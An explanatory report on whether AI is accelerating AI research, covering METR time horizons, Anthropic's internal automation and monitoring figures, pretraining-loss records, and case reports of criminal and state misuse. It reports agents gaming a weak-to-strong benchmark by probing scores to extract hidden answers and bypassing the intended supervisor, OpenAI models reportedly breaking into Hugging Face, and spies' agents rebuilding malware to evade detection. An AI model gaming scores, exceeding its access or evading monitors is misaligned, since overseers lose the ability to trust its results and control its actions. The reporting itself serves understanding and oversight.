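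The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which made cheating easier. Some trained a model from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Agents also worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On a separate coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to assess, so they didn't need the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tests hard to cheat on, but predicted none of these tricks.

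Wen and colleagues therefore checked whether the agents' methods worked on other data. The best method worked on both mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but not coding. They then tried one of the more successful methods, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect the signal they drew from the larger model was too weak, since they tried only one way of eliciting its preferences. The 97% result is therefore unsupported at the scale where it would matter most, though one failed attempt with one method doesn't prove that the agents' ideas can't scale.

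In a more encouraging follow-up from August 2026, Anthropic had Claude train models on its own to reduce common failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude's best method against deception beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Claude could again use ready-made benchmarks to check whether it was succeeding.

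### Choosing the next step

Anthropic came closer to testing research judgment by using records of its own researchers' work. It looked at sessions from early 2026 in which a researcher and Claude investigated an open question, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Claude models were given the work up to each moment and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

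The choice of moments favours the model. Anthropic picked them because the researcher's step had turned out badly, and even a mediocre suggestion can be better than a bad step.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with 127 moments at which the researcher's next step had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The two results allow a rough estimate of how the model would do overall. If a share p of all decisions are detours, the model wins this share of comparisons:

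0.64 × p + 0.20 × (1 − p)

The result reaches one half when p is about 0.68, so researchers would have to be wrong in about two out of three decisions for the model's judgment to match theirs. This assumes that the 20% applies to the best model and that every decision resembles one of the two sets.

Chan and colleagues cite this study as an example of AI systems judging next steps better than experts in some situations. The additional 127 moments suggest that these are mostly situations in which the experts have made a mistake.

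The rise from 51% to 64% is more useful evidence because the selection was the same for both models. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The percentages also reflect a Claude model's judgments of the suggestions, not the results of following them.

### METR's measure of task length

METR's time horizon, which Tadepalli used to estimate returns to research, is the best-known measure of how AI systems handle long tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results, which can be written like this:

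p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here p(t) is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t. The number b determines how steeply this probability falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 64-hour task.

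METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often take it for the length of time a model can work alone. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. The human times come from people who are new to the task, as a freelancer would be, so someone who already knows the code might need much less time.

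*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists most of the values below. The last comes from METR's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

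METR can locate a model's horizon only if it has enough tasks that the model fails. In January METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more, and the newest models already completed most of the collection. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore has an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that these tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a model with a true horizon of 20 hours could get much the same result as one with a horizon of 60.

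The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizon values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

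Even if AI time horizons double at a dependable rate, ability may not grow at a steady pace. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than 2-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

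A more serious problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than real research, because they are self-contained and a computer can check the result. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people assess the whole piece of work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses figures from inside AI companies to estimate the length of real tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, which he puts at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's data are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of this difference could arise because METR times people who are new to the work, and experts may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

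Performance on real tasks is improving too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. This wasn't a controlled test, since OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to hand over and may have chosen differently as the models improved.

### Programmers who were slower with AI

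In early 2025 METR tested whether AI made experienced programmers faster. Sixteen programmers worked on real tasks, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, according to the summary *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. They believed it had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, an error of about 40 percentage points.

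The slowdown result is now out of date. The best models of that spring had time horizons of about an hour and a half, and people mostly used them as assistants, whereas today's agents can take over whole tasks. The gap between what people believed and what METR measured still matters because much of the later evidence on productivity is self-reported.

METR ran another trial in late 2025, but it notes that the choice of tasks makes it hard to estimate overall productivity from either trial. People with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needs one. This saves a lot of time on the task but adds little value.

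METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people reported at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

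Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. The survey makes a real gain since early 2025 plausible but can't establish how large the gain is. The same caution applies to the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff, which Anthropic considers somewhat too high.

### Judgment and the choice of problems

METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one of these, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than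 people. Some other abilities continued to grow exponentially.

METR's finding that the models failed to design useful tests bears directly on the weak-to-strong project. Wen and colleagues concluded that once agents can improve almost any score, the bottleneck in safety research becomes designing evaluations worth improving on, which is a closely related skill. If the models' weakness persists, automated researchers will keep depending on people to define success.

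Judgment may lag because of how companies train models. Models learn well from automatic checks in coding and mathematics, but it can take months or years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Automatic benchmarks also need quick checks, so they tend to cover the same skills that training improves most. A steep rise on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of progress in skills that are hard to check quickly, such as judgment.

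In the weak-to-strong project, people made many decisions before the agents began their well-specified task. They chose the problem, the two models, the data and how to score the results, and they gave each of the nine agents a different direction to explore. Without assigned directions, the agents converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. Anthropic says setting the direction was the only meaningful role left to people, which is a fair description, but a system that designs its own successor would have to take over that role too.

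An agent that cheats by extracting the hidden answers improves its score without learning anything about how to supervise a stronger model. Wen and colleagues noticed the cheating because they knew what the task was for. An AI system in charge of its own research would have to recognise when a score no longer measured what it was meant to measure, and then give up the points it could gain by cheating.

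Anthropic replies that this kind of judgment may matter less than it seems. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. People could choose the directions while agents did everything else. This is a good argument that AI can speed up research without good judgment of its own, but it doesn't show that the research could proceed without people.

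Wen and colleagues suggest that trying many different ideas could replace good taste in choosing them. This worked in their project partly because each training run took less than two hours. Frontier training runs are far too slow for a company to try hundreds of ideas at full scale and keep the best, so someone still has to decide which small-scale results to test in a large experiment.

Anthropic also expects that AI systems may develop research judgment later, as they did the ability to explain jokes. There are early signs of this. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work. They also describe an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. But choosing the best of several given ideas is easier than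 knowing which ideas to consider, and a workshop can accept a competent paper even if its question is unimportant. In daily work at OpenAI, agents still struggle with research judgment and with planning experiments, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

A direct test would give an AI system and a human team the same budget, let the AI system choose its own research programme, and compare the results after a year or two. But companies would have replaced the system several times by then.

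## Records from inside AI companies

No company can rerun a year of research without AI, but it can compare its progress before and after its staff came to depend on AI. This comparison is weaker than a controlled test because the number of researchers and chips also grew over the same period. But it covers everything that goes into a frontier model, including the choice of research directions. Anthropic has published most of the detailed figures, and it let METR examine much of its internal data between August and October 2026.

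### Code written by Claude

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared software. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is cautious because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's work, and the code not credited to Claude includes lines that nobody wrote by hand.

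Anthropic also counted how many lines of code each engineer merged per day. The number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. It rose faster in 2026, as models worked alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code also does work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The amount of code is also growing rapidly outside the AI companies. GitHub, which stores much of the world's software,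 recorded about a billion code changes in 2025 and was on course for 14 billion in 2026.

More code also needs more checking, and human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Claude now reviews every proposed change before it is merged. Anthropic tested this review on older code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not everyone agrees.

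How often Claude finishes a job without correction is a better guide than the number of lines. On the most open-ended tasks, its success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In one such task, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another and found the cause in about two hours, where a person would have needed two or three days. The success rate also has weaknesses, because a Claude model judges whether each task succeeded and the mix of tasks changes from month to month.

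### The R&D Automation Index

In September Anthropic introduced a measure of how much of its research Claude does. The R&D Automation Index is one of three measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, alongside figures on the oversight of agents and the use of computing power. It uses a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes four of the levels:

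| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People work without AI |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a general instruction, and a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, decides what to do, then builds, tests and deploys the solution without people |

Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to rate its own work. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Claude didn't reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

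According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists for such ratings and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The line between AL3 and AL4 depends on how closely people direct the work. If engineers got used to giving shorter instructions and checking less, the share at AL4 would rise even if Claude hadn't improved. The index is a useful measure of how much people delegate, but it doesn't measure how fast the research goes.

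thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that research will plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year. Claude leading research would continue the existing trend, but near-full automation would require AL5 to rise from zero. Growth in supervised work gives little information about when supervision will become unnecessary.

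The other two measurements bear on whether people can keep up with AI agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out, and blocked about 21,000 of the month's roughly one billion decisions, or one in 47,000. A second system reviewed work afterwards and flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a person. People therefore oversee Anthropic's agents mostly by overseeing the AI systems that monitor them.

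In the single week in July that the figures cover, safety work received about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for research driven by AI. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on people than on compute.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Code counts and automation levels don't measure whether the models are improving faster, which is what matters most for an intelligence explosion. METR studied this question from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

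METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on training, computing power, staff numbers and spending on agents. It also reviewed test scores for unreleased Anthropic models but did not try out those models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member discussed a job with Anthropic during this time and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

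METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Most of the team shared this judgement, but not all, and it draws on evidence that isn't public.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

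The interval understates the uncertainty in the result. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to make assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave results from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understates how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later progress look faster than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

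Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. With only the released models, the change could be a single jump caused by one unusually good model. Including the newer ones makes it more likely that the trend has changed lastingly.

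METR says its estimate could be wrong in either direction. It could be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and because the index has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model is in practice. It could be too high because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and AI improves fastest on those. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later period look fast by comparison.

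### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute didn't start to grow faster, so it rules this out as an explanation for the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If that is right and the pace has doubled, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution. METR stresses that the 80% figure is very uncertain, and it thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

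Anthropic's staff disagree about how much of the speed-up is due to AI. One researcher told METR that AI had led staff to test many more ideas, including experiments they once skipped because they would take a day or two to program. Another said that hiring was probably the biggest cause. Both could be right, and the public data don't separate the effects of hiring from those of AI.

The most dramatic numbers come from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. In October, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee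 doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

METR (2026) had made similar criticisms in May, when it reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report to argue that the risk from automated research was still limited. METR found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. It also objected that Anthropic's argument had missed that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

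METR found that AI helped mostly by assisting human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff described early signs that this might change soon. METR also looked for obstacles that could stop an intelligence explosion and found no significant limit on algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments that would halt progress within 12 months. But it has little confidence in that finding, because its understanding of these limits changed several times as more detailed data came in.

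### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative, including key measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and point out where they depended on missing material. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

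Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. The argument is reasonable for a new training method, but less so for figures such as the growth in research staff. It also doesn't explain why governments or a second group of evaluators couldn't see the full version in confidence.

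Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and other work, before METR reached any conclusion. The 6% and 12% that Anthropic published in September are therefore still the only figures.

The assessment revealed a gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) noted at the time that the company had become less confident of this because models had nearly reached the top scores on its most concrete tests. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration",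 as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The small difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches "dramatic acceleration" when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in the autumn that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has.

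METR's published figures don't quite establish that. The policy compares progress with the fastest earlier rate, but METR compared it with the average from March 2024 to October 2025 and warned that Anthropic's growth in that period may have been unusually slow. Compared with a faster period, the same progress would give a factor below 2. Cotra's reading is plausible, but Anthropic could disagree with it without contradicting the public evidence.

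### OpenAI's records and pretraining loss

In early September, OpenAI reported on its efforts to automate research. According to Ghaffary, OpenAI disclosed in the update that it had paused some training after discovering that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The company aims to build an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028, and says it is making strong progress. Its figures support this, showing that agents' success on real research tasks doubled between March and October, but those tasks take a few hours.

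On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a different kind of record. It covers the pretraining loss of the company's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model from November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. For a text of N tokens, the usual formula is:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect model would have a loss of 0. One that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity, which is e^loss. The second model's perplexity is 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

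OpenAI measured the loss on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR analysed the published values and found that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. This is surprising because, under the usual scaling laws, each further reduction of the same size takes a larger multiple of computing power, so progress should slow unless companies find better methods or spend much more.

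The sevenfold figure doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained why when he published his company's own loss record on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss reflects only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from the results, and this can make it much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. The Chinese news report IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures that Kaplan used for OpenAI's models:

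| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equal in loss but 22 points apart in capability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third in capability. Three versions of Claude Sonnet have capability scores of 130, 133 and 140 at almost the same loss.

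Given these figures, part of the sevenfold acceleration may be a return to better pretraining. During part of the earlier period, OpenAI improved its best models mainly through reinforcement learning, while their loss barely moved. Even a much smaller speed-up would still contradict the expected slowdown.

Kaplan's post contains more direct evidence that software is behind the recent progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer, including some that were the most capable in the world at their release. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the record also includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the last of them scores clearly higher than Fable 5.2, the best Claude model on sale. The low training figures fit METR's finding that faster growth in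 training compute didn't cause the acceleration. But they don't show how much compute Anthropic used for the experiments that led up to each final training run, and Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Two companies have published evidence of faster progress in 2026, based on quite different measures. Neither measure shows what caused the faster progress. For example, a fall in pretraining loss looks the same whether the idea behind it came from a person, an AI system or both.

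### From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic's figures seem to contradict each other at first sight:

| What Anthropic or METR measured | When | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, compared with 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 |
| Output per researcher, median of a staff poll | March 2026 | about 4 |
| Productivity at one's own work, Slack polls | October 2026 | about 12 |
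| Growth in benchmark scores, compared with the earlier rate | October 2025 to October 2026 | 1.9 |

Researchers disagree about how the first three relate to the last, partly because "four times as productive" can mean several things. In April, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed a strict interpretation in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Under this interpretation, AI speeds up Anthropic's labour fourfold if the company would be equally happy to give up its AI tools and have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, reading and thinking. Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful in April, and wrote that a real fourfold gain would make it expect advanced AI much sooner.

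A twelvefold gain in the strict sense is hard to reach because AI has to help with nearly everything. Someone who gets twelve times as much done can spend at most a twelfth of the old working week, or about three hours and twenty minutes out of forty, on anything that AI doesn't speed up. Waiting for a training run easily takes longer. Most people who answer such a poll are probably thinking only of the tasks they gave to the AI. A METR note from the summer, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, also gives a much more cautious estimate than the staff polls, putting the plausible gain at more than twofold.

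Cotra instead starts by supposing that AI has doubled the pace of progress, then reasons in three steps about how much faster the researchers must have become.

A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the software that uses that power. If each used to contribute half of the growth in capability, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If software used to contribute two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and the share due to AI.

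Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, the pace of software progress rises only with the square root of labour. Improving software 2 to 3 times as fast would then take 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the same pace takes more labour after a year of rapid progress than at the start. This brings Cotra's estimate to a factor of perhaps 10 today. She compares it to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside.

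The argument doesn't depend much on how well labour can replace experiments, at least at these speeds. With Forethought's formula for poor substitutes, the second step gives a range of about 4.5 to 12, close to Cotra's 4 to 9. Uncertainty about the speed-up matters far more. The same two steps require researchers to be 2 to 3 times as productive if overall progress is 1.3 times as fast, which METR considers possible, and 16 to 25 times as productive if it is 3 times as fast.

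Cotra finds it striking that her factor of 10 is close to the 12 from the Slack polls. Given a possible range from 2 to 25, the match is weak confirmation. The calculation does show that a large gain for each researcher is compatible with a modest gain for the company, so someone who believes METR's estimate can't dismiss the polls merely because 12 is much larger than 2. The difference from Redwood Research's view may also be partly due to timing. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the April post, helped Cotra with her modelling in November, and Anthropic's models had improved a great deal in the meantime.

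Whether the estimate is right matters more for the future than for the present. If researchers are already ten times as productive but overall progress has only doubled, then the need to run experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas are offsetting most of the gain, and doubling the pace again will take enormous further improvements in AI. Cotra, however, expects researchers' productivity to keep growing as the models improve, and calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

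### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Acceleration is easy to confuse with a self-sustaining loop because both begin with AI making research faster, but the growth model helps to distinguish them. Cunningham and colleagues found that software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. If AI suddenly doubled each researcher's productivity and then got no better, software progress would at first be twice as fast. But the company would run through the easier ideas sooner, and with r at 1, the pace after a year would be only 1.2 times the old one. To keep the pace doubled for the whole year, AI would have to raise researchers' productivity from 2 to 6 times its original level.

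If METR is right that Anthropic sustained a roughly doubled pace, AI's contribution probably grew during the year. The Slack polls suggest the same, since the reported gain doubled within a few months. A growing contribution is stronger evidence for the feedback loop than a single jump in productivity would be.

This evidence doesn't show that the loop could continue by itself. Anthropic kept hiring and buying computing power throughout, which partly produced the better AI tools. A loop is self-sustaining only if progress would keep accelerating with the same staff and chips. Nobody has tested this, and a company racing its competitors has no reason to. AI systems also don't yet do the research alone. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI can't build its own successor but may be able to in the near future.

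Some of the missing information would be fairly simple to collect. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of staff. A rising share could be a sign that AI systems are replacing researchers. The paper also proposes measuring whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, and whether people can still oversee the work. Outsiders currently depend on "patchy, voluntary releases", according to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. METR had data on Anthropic's staff numbers, training compute and spending on agents, but could publish only part of what it learned from them. These data are much of what an outsider would need to estimate the strength of the self-improvement loop.

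## Case reports of criminals and states using AI

Much of the detailed evidence on AI misuse comes from AI companies' records of what customers do with their models. The companies publish this evidence as case reports. Each report describes one operation, including who seems to have run it, what they used AI for, how far they got and how the company intervened. A careful report can establish that a kind of misuse happens, but not how often, and collecting a hundred of them doesn't solve that problem.

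### How companies find misuse

Many investigations begin with an automatic filter. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research into mutations that make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

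Filters can't catch everything, because many attackers split a harmful project into requests that look harmless, such as asking for a supplier's prices or a bit of navigation code. Investigators therefore look at accounts as well as conversations and check, for instance, whether a new account connects through the same servers as accounts they have already banned. Sometimes they rely on outside tips, as when All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Wagner mercenary group, led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

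Google can also study attacks from the victims' side, which can detect attackers whatever AI model they use. Its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins for the organisations affected, and its researchers look for servers that attackers have carelessly left open to the internet. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes one such server, which held more than 23,800 stolen access keys and other secrets.

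An AI company can see from its logs what attackers asked for, but often not what happened next. Investigators of a break-in can see the damage, but they may have to guess from the attackers' code whether AI helped write it.

When a company identifies an operation, it bans the accounts, adjusts its filters and often warns other companies and the authorities. Bans don't always last. The operator of the platform for life scientists regained access within days, then changed the software to send more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse.

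### What Anthropic chose to publish

Anthropic's report of 10 September 2026 covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operations fall into seven types of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, conventional weapons, biological misuse, fraud, and illicit distillation, in which a rival secretly trains its own model on Claude's answers.

Anthropic picked notable cases rather than typical ones, and the chapter lengths reflect this. Influence operations get 40 pages, while fraud gets only four, covering a single case. An ordinary scam is unlikely to be included, however many people it cheats.

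Distillation differs from the other six areas because Anthropic itself is the main victim. The company attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Anthropic argues that distillation endangers everyone, since the copied abilities come without Claude's safeguards, but it also has an obvious commercial interest in stopping its competitors. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* points out that Anthropic was planning to offer shares to the public that autumn. A company in that position may want to look vigilant, though publishing a long list of crimes committed with its product could also hurt its reputation.

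To judge uplift by speed, scale and depth, Anthropic has to compare an operation that used AI with a similar one that didn't. AI might, for example, cut a break-in from weeks to hours, or let one person attack fifty organisations instead of five. The logs cover only the operation that used AI, so investigators have to base the comparison on what they know about similar attacks before AI.

### Spies who automated the repair of their malware

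Anthropic links a group it calls GTG-20006 to Russian state espionage. The attribution fits public reporting that connects the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking operation. Anthropic identified more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies.

The group was especially interested in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone components, stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system, and spent several days working out how the system was built. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records in an unrelated break-in at a North African government authority.

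The spy group GTG-20006 gave AI agents much of the work of keeping its malicious software undetected. Once security companies learn to recognise a piece of malicious software, spies have to write something new, which normally takes skilled people and time. Some of GTG-20006's agents checked whether security products could detect the group's tools, and others altered and rebuilt any detected tool until it no longer raised an alarm. The agents also helped to research targets, send deceptive emails and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

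Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden of this contest back onto defenders, because attackers can now, "at least in theory", repair their tools faster than defenders can learn to detect them. That qualification matters because, although this cycle defeats products that look for known malicious files, defenders can also watch for unusual behaviour. Sally Vincent of the security company Exabeam made this point about a later wave of AI-driven attacks in Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Monitoring can flag a strange pattern of data access even when the attacker uses legitimate tools and a valid password.

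The case is also stronger evidence that AI makes attackers faster than that it gives them new abilities. Anthropic observed a capable attacker getting through more work. A state intelligence service could always hire programmers, and groups like this one stole government secrets long before they had AI.

### One software provider and 200 of its clients

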